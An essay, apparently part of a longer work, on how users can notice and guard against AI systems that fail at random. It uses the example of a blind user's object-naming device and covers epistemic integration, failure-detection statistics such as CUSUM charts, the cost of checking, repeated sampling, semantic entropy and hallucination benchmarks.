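Naeem and Hauser's main answer is that people should integrate AI into their thinking so that they would notice if it stopped being reliable. This kind of reliance on a process is called epistemic integration. The idea comes from virtue reliabilism, which explains knowledge in terms of a person's reliable abilities. Philosophers in this tradition, such as John Greco, Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos, use epistemic integration to explain how a new skill or instrument can become one of those abilities.

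A tool can be part of someone's mind without being integrated in this sense, a distinction Naeem and Hauser take from Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup. Naeem and Hauser think Wheeler really fears this case, in which a person forms beliefs through the AI as smoothly as through their own eyes but cannot tell when those beliefs have gone wrong.

Saira can reach epistemic integration by reflection. She learns when EarSpeak is reliable and why by studying its algorithm and training data, and by reading about its updates and how engineers correct its quirks. With use, she stops noticing the device, but she keeps this knowledge, and Naeem and Hauser expect her to notice that something is wrong if it starts missing tables again.

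This route is difficult with AI, because even the engineers who build a neural network may not know why it works or where it will fail. Naeem and Hauser suggest that users could rely on expert testimony or a good track record instead. Saira can learn from either how often EarSpeak is wrong, and a published list of weaknesses may lead her to be careful in poor light. But if the fault has no pattern, she can learn from neither which word to doubt.

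The other route is long use, which requires no understanding of the device. Saira uses EarSpeak to form many different beliefs, and she bases further beliefs on those. They all have to fit with things she sees no reason to doubt, such as the feel of a door handle or what a friend tells her. Naeem and Hauser argue that, in time, these connections make her sensitive to whether the process is working properly, so she notices a failure even while using the device without attending to it. Developing this sensitivity takes longer than reflection, and until she has it she has little protection.

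Naeem and Hauser offer no experiments showing that long use has this effect. Research on complacency gives some reason to doubt it, since people kept missing the failures of a computer whose reliability never changed. But those people practised for two hours and had other tasks to do, whereas Saira uses EarSpeak for months and acts on its output all day. She gets far more chances to notice when a wrong word doesn't fit the rest of her experience.

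A person also can't easily tell whether they have this sensitivity. Naeem and Hauser set aside an earlier view of Pritchard's, on which a process can become integrated simply by producing true beliefs for long enough, because such a user wouldn't necessarily notice a failure. Yet as long as EarSpeak works, a user with the right sensitivity and a user who has merely had a long run of good answers may feel equally confident. Only a failure would show the difference, and users see few failures when a fault is rare.

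### What makes someone doubt an answer

Whichever route Saira takes, she needs something that makes her doubt EarSpeak at the right moment. Philosophers call this a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the belief's source.

Naeem and Hauser illustrate a rebutting defeater with a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting a vein. She knows from years of training that surgeons must handle that vein with great care, so she suspects the AI is wrong. Non-experts can sometimes spot an error with only rough knowledge. Faiza asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. If it answers that they get it directly from the sun, she will know this is wrong because the deep sea is dark. But she may well believe it if it says they eat certain rocks, which is also false.

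Probability helps to explain why one wrong answer gives itself away and another doesn't. Suppose EarSpeak names an object. Let $r$ be its failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that produce this particular word, and $q$ the probability, before Saira hears anything, that such an object is in front of her. When $r$ and $q$ are small, the odds that the word is wrong are roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \approx \frac{r \times s}{q}$$

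Suppose EarSpeak fails 1% of the time and one failure in a thousand comes out as "panda". If the chance of meeting a panda on a city street is one in ten million, "panda" is about 100 times more likely to be wrong than right. But if one failure in ten comes out as "desk", and a tenth of the objects in Saira's office are desks, "desk" is about 100 times more likely to be right than wrong.

Saira should therefore reject the panda and believe in the desk. When the desk turns out to be a table, she hasn't been careless, because her belief was supported by evidence that happened to be misleading. The cardiologist is in a strong position because she knows that cutting the vein is very unlikely to be right. But she would be in Saira's position if she asked the AI about two treatments that seemed equally good to her, and people often consult an AI about hard choices like that.

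A user can notice an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the source, without knowing anything about the subject. Naeem and Hauser's examples are a calculator that flickers and C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, which often tells people that it isn't working at its best. The stray Thai greetings in Claude's English answers were a warning of this kind, but users whose requests went to the wrong servers usually saw no such warning.

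### Naeem and Hauser's recommendations

Naeem and Hauser recommend several ways to help people notice failures sooner. The table shows the purpose of each and how much it would help with a fault that has no pattern.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Effect on unpatterned faults |
|---|---|---|
| Put reliability before an early release | Fewer mistakes to catch | Helps, because fewer failures occur |
| Give a level of confidence with each answer | Users can rely on the confident answers only | Helps if confidence falls when the fault occurs |
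| Make failures obvious, for example by shutting down | Users stop and pay attention | Helps if the device can detect the fault |
| Have experts use expert systems, and keep training experts | Experts notice answers that conflict with their knowledge | Helps less where the expert is unsure |
| Teach the public rough knowledge of many subjects | Users notice absurd answers | Little help with plausible answers |
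| Teach people how AI works and fails | Users recognise signs of trouble | Little help if there are no signs |
| Require companies to disclose their models, algorithms and training data | Outside experts can explain weaknesses to the public | Little help with a fault that comes and goes |
| Protect the surroundings by law, for example by banning changes to road signs | AI works where it is reliable | No help with noise inside the machine |
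| Keep AI noticeable if it makes many subtle errors | Users check its answers consciously | Helps users who have something to check against |

The advice on confidence has a problem, because Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents' stated confidence often did little to distinguish their failures from their successes. A device that is ready to shut down at the first sign of trouble may also keep running after a fault, because silent data corruption raises no alarm.

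Obvious failures also have a drawback for people who depend on a device. Naeem and Hauser admit that it might seem better for EarSpeak to keep giving its best estimate than to shut down, but they think shutting down may be safer because it forces Saira to pay attention. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would ask what she does next. If she has lost the habit of using a cane and EarSpeak goes silent in the middle of a road, she knows it has failed but may not be able to cope. The two recommendations are therefore both needed: a device should fail obviously, and its users should keep enough skill to manage when it does.

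Naeem and Hauser concede a lot to Wheeler. They accept that some failures are too subtle for anyone to detect in transparent use, and they recommend, as a precaution, that AI prone to enough of these failures stay noticeable to the user, though they don't say how many would be enough. Wheeler thought transparency could still be right for simpler tools. So the two sides mainly disagree about how much AI should be kept noticeable, and both tend to assume that someone who attends to a subtle error has a good chance of catching it.

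### Reliable enough, and still wrong

Naeem and Hauser don't think a rare error necessarily counts against a user or a device. For philosophers in their tradition, a process is reliable if it produces far more true beliefs than false ones, so an EarSpeak that is right 99% of the time easily qualifies.

They make this point about altered road signs. At a junction, a driver is as likely to expect a right-of-way sign as a stop sign, so if a vision system mistakes one for the other, she has no reason to think it is wrong (no "rebutting defeater"). Naeem and Hauser answer that if the system has always been vulnerable to such attacks and they are rare, her false belief is regrettable, but the process by which she formed it is still reliable. They compare her with a driver who crosses a junction because someone has stolen the stop sign, and who has also formed a false belief responsibly. Individuals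 can't be expected to know every subtle way their beliefs could go wrong, and society protects them by making it illegal to tamper with signs.

This is convincing about blame, but it bears less on whether relying on the device is wise, because counting true and false beliefs leaves out how much harm a false one does. If Saira hears 50 words a day and 1% are wrong, she hears about 180 wrong words a year. The process that gave her the beliefs is equally reliable whether those words cause no falls or twenty.

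It also makes epistemic integration a weaker safeguard than it appears. An integrated user would notice if the process stopped being reliable. But if EarSpeak's failure rate rose from one word in a thousand to one in a hundred, it would still produce far more true beliefs than false ones, so it would still count as reliable. Saira could miss that change, and every wrong word, and still meet the definition. When she is about to step forward, she needs to be able to notice that the device's latest answer is wrong, which is a different ability from noticing that the device has become unreliable.

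### Does an extended mind need a transparent tool?

Since Wheeler's first paper, philosophers have increasingly questioned whether a tool must be transparent to extend the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, argue that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a person's experience of a tool can't settle whether it is part of their mind. *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* calls this view a new consensus but argues against it. It holds that transparency is about how someone uses a tool, and that a person can use a tool transparently while attending to it.

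Wheeler had foreseen part of the difficulty in the case of biofeedback equipment, which lets people observe the activity of their own brains. If only transparent things belong to the mind, the brain would seem to stop being part of the mind whenever someone watched it, which is hard to believe. Wheeler suggests that such a person still experiences the world through their brain, so it is both transparent and visible. Naeem and Hauser rely on a similar idea when they let Saira use EarSpeak to investigate EarSpeak.

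If Smart and colleagues are right, keeping EarSpeak noticeable wouldn't necessarily keep its mistakes out of Saira's mind. There would still be a practical reason to keep it noticeable, since that could help her catch a mistake. Naeem and Hauser think their position still holds too, because if people can rely responsibly on a tool they don't notice, they can surely do so with one they notice a little.

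On Wheeler's account, the mind grows when a tool disappears from attention and shrinks when the tool breaks and attracts attention. If this transparency is necessary for a tool to be part of the mind, EarSpeak would stop being part of Saira's mind whenever she noticed one of its unpatterned mistakes. Oddly, the only mistakes that counted as her own beliefs would then be those she hadn't noticed and so had no chance to reject.

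Osler gives the example of "LLM-Otto", who has replaced his notebook with a chatbot that has a memory of their conversations. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and among the real ones it lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. He sets off across Manhattan to find a place he now "remembers". Osler argues that because the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, the error has distorted the remembering itself, rather than simply giving him a false statement. A generated photograph of Otto at the museum could make the false memory more vivid.

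Otto also has no independent memory to act as a rebutting defeater, which is why he uses the chatbot. The museum's name sounds plausible, and the other places on the list are real. He will find out eventually, because the museum isn't there. If the chatbot had named a real museum he had never liked, he might have spent a pleasant afternoon there and never discovered the mistake.

A chatbot can also feel like another person. Osler points out that people often ask someone else to confirm what they perceive or remember, and that a chatbot can seem to do this. Otto might ask whether he really liked the museum and take a friendly "yes" as a second opinion, although it comes from the same system that made the error.

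Discouraging people from building AI into their thinking may be unrealistic. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that building hybrid thinking systems from available resources is basic human nature. Some of these resources may give users even less to notice than EarSpeak does. White, Clark and colleagues (2025) discuss homes and classrooms where networked devices learn about people and act in the background, without an explicit interface. They find that the traditional conditions for an extended mind, including transparency, do not fit such places well. If a random error dims the lights or changes the heating in such a room, the people there may not know that a machine made a decision.

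## How long does it take to notice a random fault, and when does checking pay?

A user who can't predict when an AI will fail can still learn, in time, how often it does. Suppose each use fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ uses in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of meeting at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

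If EarSpeak gets one word in a hundred wrong, Saira has a 50% chance of hearing a wrong word within 69 words and a 95% chance within 299. At 50 words a day, 299 words take her six days.

She also has to realise that the word was wrong. If she recognises only one failure in five, she notices a failure in 0.2% of words, and it takes 1,497 words, or about a month, to have a 95% chance of noticing one. By then she will have heard about 15 wrong words.

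| Failure rate | Uses for a 95% chance of meeting a failure | Uses if the user recognises one failure in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

A device that fails once in a thousand uses is ten times safer than one that fails once in a hundred, but its user takes ten times as long to find out that it fails at all. Even then, the user can't work out the failure rate from one failure. One wrong word in Saira's first hundred is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

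### What a clean record shows

Suppose Saira has heard 300 words and none of them was wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, she would have a 5% chance of hearing no errors, so the rate is probably below about 1%. In general, after $n$ uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule works only if she would have noticed every failure. If she notices one in five, 300 words with no apparent error show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. The rule also assumes that the device hasn't changed, so she should start counting again after an update.

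*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applied the rule to 140 short financial briefs written by a small Claude model. All were correct, which puts the error rate below about 2.1%. Lijo calls this limit generous because the briefs covered only 20 sets of company filings and so were not fully independent.

### Telling a decline from bad luck

Saira may also want to know whether EarSpeak has got worse. Suppose it used to get 1% of words wrong, and an update raises this to 3%. She could count the mistakes in each block of 1,000 words, but she would have to wait for the end of a block. A sequential test uses each result as it arrives.

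The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a sequential test that began in manufacturing in the 1950s. It is now also a common way to monitor surgeons' results, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. To use one, Saira would keep a score that starts at zero and never falls below it. She would add 60 points for each wrong word and subtract 1 for each right word. If the score reached 320, she would conclude that the device had probably got worse.

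These numbers come from rescaling a chart that Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues analysed in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*. The chart suits a rise in the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%. At the higher rate, a wrong word is 2.5 times as likely and a right word is only 1.5% less likely, so one wrong word is about as strong evidence for the higher rate as 60 right words are against it.

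At a failure rate of 1%, Saira hears 99 right words for each wrong one, so the 60 points from a mistake often disappear before the next one. At 3%, she hears a wrong word about every 33 words. If mistakes came at exactly that interval, each would add 60 points and the 32 right words between them would subtract 32, so the score would pass 320 at the eleventh mistake, after 363 words. With random timing, the exact average is 360 words, or about a week.

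The score can also reach 320 by chance when nothing has changed. Lowering the limit would give her an earlier warning but more false alarms. The table compares two limits that Saccucci and colleagues analysed. With the lower one, two wrong words no more than 60 words apart are enough to trigger a warning.

| Alarm limit | Average words between false alarms at 1% | Average words to detect 2% | Average words to detect 3% | Average words to detect 10% |
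|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 29,249 | 952 | 360 | 66 |
| 61 | 321 | 121 | 73 | 20 |

With the higher limit, Saira would have a false alarm about every 19 months. With the lower one, she would detect the decline in a day and a half, but she would also have a false alarm every six days and might soon ignore them all. The right limit depends on how harmful a delay would be and how disruptive a false alarm would be. For this reason, *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that estimate patients' risk of disease, recommends no default limit. Its strictest limit produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but detection was slower, so a degraded model would have continued scoring patients for longer.

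Saira can detect a fault sooner after an update by starting the score at 160 instead of zero. If the update has raised the failure rate to 3%, she will detect the increase after an average of 218 words instead of 360. If the rate hasn't changed, she will still check an average of 27,880 words before a false alarm.

These delays apply only if she recognises every mistake. If she recognises one in five, the rate she sees rises only from 0.2% to 0.6%. Her score tends to climb only when she notices more than one mistake per 61 words, so this chart would almost never raise an alarm. She could adjust the points to suit the lower rates, but the chart would then take about 1,800 words to detect the change.

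Developers have a faster method, because they can give the same questions to the old and new versions of a model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking only at questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 60 of these, and the old version got 40 right and the new one 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the old one would happen less than 1% of the time. The overall scores, say 80% and 78%, would be much less convincing, because scores from two separate tests of this size typically differ by about 1.8 points by chance.

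Kübler and colleagues could confirm declines as small as 0.3%, but detecting such small declines takes many questions. If noise changed the result on a tenth of the questions, a paired test would need about 15,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.6 points, like the one estimated earlier for Claude's routing error.

Users rarely have the old version or an answer key, but outsiders can detect that a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months, using the probabilities the models gave to a single token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A change may not make a service worse, but it is a good reason for users to stop relying on its past record of success.

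### When failures come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Claude's routing error broke this assumption, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too.

Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, model clustering with a correlation $\rho$ between each result and the next:

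$$P(\text{fail after a success}) = p(1-\rho) \qquad P(\text{fail after a failure}) = p+\rho(1-p)$$

With an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the risk of failure is 0.9% after a right word and 10.9% after a wrong one. The failures bunch together, so the runs of correct words between them are longer. Saira now needs 332 words instead of 299 for a 95% chance of meeting a failure, and 597 if the correlation is 0.5. In the extreme case, EarSpeak connects to one server each morning, and on one day in a hundred that server gets every word wrong. She would then need 299 days for the same chance, and 300 perfect words would count as only six independent trials.

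Clusters also cause false alarms, because several failures in a row quickly raise the score. At a correlation of 0.1, the CUSUM with the higher limit gives a false alarm every 12,661 uses instead of every 29,249, although the average failure rate is the same.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. Mousavi and Reynolds compared charts with limits that gave a false alarm about every 17,000 uses. An ordinary CUSUM detected a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% after 322 uses when the correlation was 0.05, and after 426 when it was 0.2. A version that gives less weight to a failure immediately following another took 307 and 350 uses, respectively. Using that version requires an estimate of how strongly failures cluster, which takes far more failures than most users ever see.

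### When a check pays for itself

Knowing the failure rate helps a user decide whether to check the AI's answers. Suppose a check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of failures, and each uncaught failure costs $L$. Without a check, the average loss per use is $pL$. With one, the user pays $c$ and still loses $p(1-d)L$ on average from the failures that the check misses. The check pays when

$$pL > c + p(1-d)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,d\,L > c$$

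The left side of the second inequality is the average loss that the check prevents. (If correcting a caught failure costs $r$, then $L-r$ replaces $L$.) With a failure rate of 1%, a perfect check is worth doing if a failure costs more than 100 times as much as the check. If the check catches only one failure in five, that threshold rises to 500 times.

A user who knows the pattern in a fault can check only the risky uses. Without a pattern, $p$ is the same for every use, so if the other quantities are also the same, the user should check either every use or none. If neither option makes the AI worthwhile, the user should stop using it.

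Suppose a company uses an AI to read invoices, and the AI misreads 1% of them. Checking an invoice costs \$2 and catches 90% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs \$200. Each check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × \$200 = \$1.80, which is less than the \$2 it costs.

Now suppose 84% of the failures occur in a fifth of the cases, as with the earlier hot-day fault. If the company can recognise those cases, checking one prevents an average loss of \$7.56. The table shows the monthly costs.

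| Policy | Checks | Uncaught mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | \$0 | \$20,000 | \$20,000 |
| Check a random 20% | \$4,000 | \$16,400 | \$20,400 |
| Check everything | \$20,000 | \$2,000 | \$22,000 |
| Check the risky 20% | \$4,000 | \$4,880 | \$8,880 |

If the company doesn't know the pattern, its best policy costs \$20,000 a month, which is \$11,120 more than if it did. If the AI saves \$15,000 a month in wages, it is worth using only when the company knows which invoices to check.

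Checking a random fifth doesn't make the other invoices any safer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among answers that nobody reviews. If reviewers look at a share $b$ of the answers and these contain a share $R$ of the errors, the rate among the rest is

$$p\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

The risky fifth contains 84% of the errors, compared with about 20% in a random fifth, so the error rate among the rest is only 0.2% instead of 1%.

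In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) found the same difficulty in tests of AI on financial documents. To keep the remaining errors reliably within 1%, people had to review all the output of a tool that gave no sign of its confidence, compared with 49% of the output of a tool that cited its sources and stated its confidence.

If a misread invoice cost \$400, checking every invoice would cut the total cost from \$40,000 to \$24,000. But this assumes that staff still catch 90% of the mistakes. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects. At that rate, a \$2 check saves money only if a mistake costs more than about \$513.

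### How thorough should a check be?

A person can also check every case briefly or thoroughly. In Lijo's model, a reviewer searches a draft for a single possible error, which takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average. The chance of having missed it so far shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. The reviewer should stop when another minute of searching would cost more than it saves, which gives a checking time of

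$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{p(L-r)}{\kappa}$$

Here $L$ is the number of minutes lost to an uncaught error, and $r$ is the number of minutes a repair takes. If the result is negative, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if nobody catches it. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 1% do, the reviewer should spend 50 seconds on each draft, and if 10% do, about 12 minutes.

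In this model, as long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, a reviewer who knows the rate will let errors through in 0.85% of drafts. Within that range, a better AI reduces the time spent checking but lets just as many errors through. To let fewer through, the company could make each error easier to find.

A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will check less, but can lose about 33 minutes more per draft to the extra errors than they save on checking. The opposite mistake wastes only 7 minutes. Someone unsure how often an AI fails should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

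Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, a version of Claude that could look up nine figures in company accounts. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of its reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of each lookup and each error, so the result may not apply to people, who usually have to guess both.

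### Why random audits can pay

People check answers to catch mistakes or to estimate how often the AI makes them. The rule $pdL > c$ covers only the first purpose. A check can cost more than it saves by catching mistakes and still be worthwhile if the result might change how the company uses the AI.

Suppose the invoice company doesn't know the AI's failure rate. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average is still 1%, so on this information it should check nothing. But if the rate is 3%, checking everything would save \$34,000 a month.

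The company could check 300 random invoices and start checking everything if it finds at least four mistakes. It will find that many about 96% of the time if the rate is 3%, and about 5% of the time if the rate is 0.5%. In the second case, checking everything would waste \$11,000 a month. The average gain in the following month is therefore

$$0.2 \times 0.96 \times \$34{,}000 - 0.8 \times 0.05 \times \$11{,}000 \approx \$6{,}100$$

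The 300 checks cost \$600 but catch mistakes that would have cost \$540 on average, so the audit's net cost is \$60.

The audit would be worth much less if the two possible rates were 0.5% and 1%. Checking everything isn't worthwhile at either rate, so no audit result should change the company's decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) found that AI models often paid for tests of this kind. In one scenario, six of seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

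Audited cases must be chosen at random to give a fair estimate of the failure rate. Staff who check only suspicious-looking invoices will overestimate the rate if their suspicions are good, and they may miss a new fault that affects ordinary invoices. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of how well people understand AI-produced research, recommends choosing some cases at random to track trends. It calculates that if a quarter of the cases would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same formula, a failure rate of 1% would require 459 audits.

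An audit also finds failures that users don't recognise. If a sighted friend checked 300 of EarSpeak's words against the real objects, Saira would learn roughly as much as she would from 1,500 words on her own.

Regular audits can also supply the results for a CUSUM. If the company audits 300 random invoices a month and its auditors miss almost nothing, detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% will take about 360 audits, or five weeks. In that time the AI will have read 12,000 invoices and made about 240 more mistakes than usual. Auditing more invoices each month would shorten the delay, at \$2 per audit.

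### Checking where a mistake would cost most

Even when every use is equally likely to fail, some failures do more harm than others, and users can often see in advance where the stakes are high. The checking rule then gives a minimum stake:

$$L > \frac{c}{p\,d}$$

For the invoice company, this is \$2 / (0.01 × 0.9), or about \$222. Suppose a mistake costs \$2,100 on the largest 5% of invoices and \$100 on the rest, which keeps the average at \$200. Checking only the large invoices costs \$1,000 a month and prevents \$9,450 in losses on average. The total monthly cost, including checking, falls from \$20,000 to \$11,550, even though the company still can't predict which invoices the AI will misread.

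This policy doesn't require a precise failure rate. If the rate were 0.2% instead of 1%, the minimum stake would rise to about \$1,111, and the company should still check the large invoices. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of when people should confirm an AI agent's steps, suggests that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions whatever the estimated accuracy. The case for such a check is even stronger if an attacker may be causing the faults.

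Saira can apply the same rule without doing the sums. She can't tell which of EarSpeak's words will be wrong, but she knows where a mistake would matter. She can sweep the ground with her cane on a railway platform, where a mistake at the edge could kill her, and rely on EarSpeak alone in her living room, where a mistake about a cushion isn't dangerous.

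## What can make a random fault visible or harmless?

When Saira sweeps a railway platform with her cane, she does the checking herself, but the device, or the company that runs it, can do some of it for her. The simplest way is to run the AI more than once and compare the answers.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, each run has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If the system runs three times and gives the majority answer, it is wrong only when at least two of the runs are wrong:

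$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Three runs therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five runs cut it to 0.9%.

### Errors with a common cause

Errors in the same AI are rarely independent. Every run uses the same weights and the same question, and often the same hardware, so whatever spoils one run may spoil them all. Let $c$ be the probability that a shared cause makes every run wrong, and let $e$ be the chance that a run goes wrong by itself when there is no shared cause. The majority of three runs is then wrong with probability

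$$c + (1-c)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

The table keeps the error rate of a single run at 10% and changes only how many of the errors have a common cause.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Error rate, majority of three | Error rate, majority of very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Real agents seem to be well down this table. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79% of the GAIA questions. If its errors had been independent, a retry after a failure would also have worked 79% of the time, but the estimate from Rabanser and colleagues' data was 24%.

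Taking a majority vote across several runs can make errors more frequent. If a model gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, the majority answer from three runs is wrong 65% of the time.

Repetition works better when the runs have less in common. EarSpeak could take a new picture each time, send the pictures to different servers, or use another company's model for one of the three runs. Each change removes some shared causes of error but leaves others. For example, two companies may have trained their models on much the same text. Asking again may change very little. During Claude's routing error in 2025, someone who repeated a question in the same conversation would probably have reached the same wrong server.

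Repeating a request can expose sampling noise, rounding noise and a bit that flipped once, because these are likely to differ between runs. If damaged weights make every run give the same wrong answer, repetition won't expose the fault.

### Disagreement as a warning

Saira doesn't always need a majority. If two runs disagree, that alone is a reason to use her cane.

If two runs each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the questions. These disagreements reveal 90% of the first run's errors. When the runs agree, their answer is wrong only 1.2% of the time. If half of each run's errors instead come from a cause that affects both runs, disagreement reveals fewer than half of the first run's errors, and the answers they agree on are wrong 5.8% of the time.

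Comparing longer answers is harder, because two correct answers can use different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers to a question and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, which it tests by asking whether each answer implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

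$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of the answers in group $g$, or the total probability the model gives them. Suppose EarSpeak produces ten differently worded answers. If all ten mean "a table", the semantic entropy is 0. If five mean "a table" and five mean "a desk", it is 0.69. A measure that compared only the wording would put each answer in its own group and give 2.3 in both cases.

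The method needs some randomness in the sampling, because at temperature zero the ten answers would be nearly identical even if two tokens were almost tied.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models were small and dated from 2023. The method is designed to detect one kind of mistake, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from run to run. Their example is a model that sometimes gives the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text was wrong.

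Later work suggests that this gap matters. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, studied questions that a model could answer correctly every time, until a trivial change in the prompt made it give a wrong answer with high certainty. Existing methods for reducing invented answers worked less well on these cases than on others. The failures that Wan and Wang produced by combining image and text changes raise the same difficulty, because most recurred on a second run and repeated samples may therefore all agree on the wrong answer.

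Ten samples also take about ten times as much computing as one. That may be reasonable for a medical question where sampling noise is common, but it would be a very large amount of extra computing to guard against hardware faults that affect perhaps one request in 400 million.

### Declining to answer

A system can also warn the user by saying that it doesn't know. Developers have had little reason to encourage this, because most tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

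*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that changes the incentive to guess. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and subtracts nothing for declining. A guess with probability $q$ of being right adds $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when $q$ is above 50%.

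That is still far too lenient for Saira. If a wrong word does her 30 times as much harm as a right word does good, as in the earlier example, EarSpeak should speak only when it is more than about 97% likely to be right.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. It shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined to answer. The rate varies widely among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

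These percentages are shares of the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get 59% of all questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, the first gives wrong answers to about 12 of the remaining 20 questions and declines to answer about 8. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about one wrong answer and declines about 19 times. About 13% of the answers that users receive from the first model are wrong, compared with about 1% from the second.

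A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 led the test with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and left only about 9% unanswered or partly answered. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a real change, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

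### What people do with a confidence score

A system can state how confident it is instead of giving a flat answer or saying "I don't know". This helps only if the stated confidence is lower when the answer is wrong, and if people respond to it sensibly. Recent agents' confidence is often no lower when they are wrong.

Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which people answered either-or questions, such as whether a landmark was in one city or another, and then saw an AI's advice with a confidence level. They often changed their answers when the stated confidence was 80% to 90%, but tended to ignore the advice when it was 60% to 70%. When the researchers exaggerated the confidence, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%, people's accuracy rose by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task.

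Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because the AI was better than the people at these tasks, so they did well to follow it more often. It wouldn't suit someone who fears an occasional fault. If EarSpeak gave Saira a word with 65% confidence, she would be right to ignore it and use her cane, because a 35% chance of error is far more than she should accept. Inflating the number would hide that risk from her.

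The wider evidence on confidence scores is mixed. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, cite some studies in which showing an AI's uncertainty improved people's trust or performance, and others with inconclusive results. They suggest that a low score should make people rely less on that one recommendation but may make them trust the system more overall, as people trust a colleague who admits to being unsure.

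They propose to test this in a strategy game by measuring how often players accept confident suggestions and reject unconfident ones. This is a fair measure for their game because they chose AI agents whose confidence matches their results. It would be misleading for a fault that leaves confidence high, because a player could accept every faulty suggestion and still get a perfect score.

### Why a fault can leave confidence high

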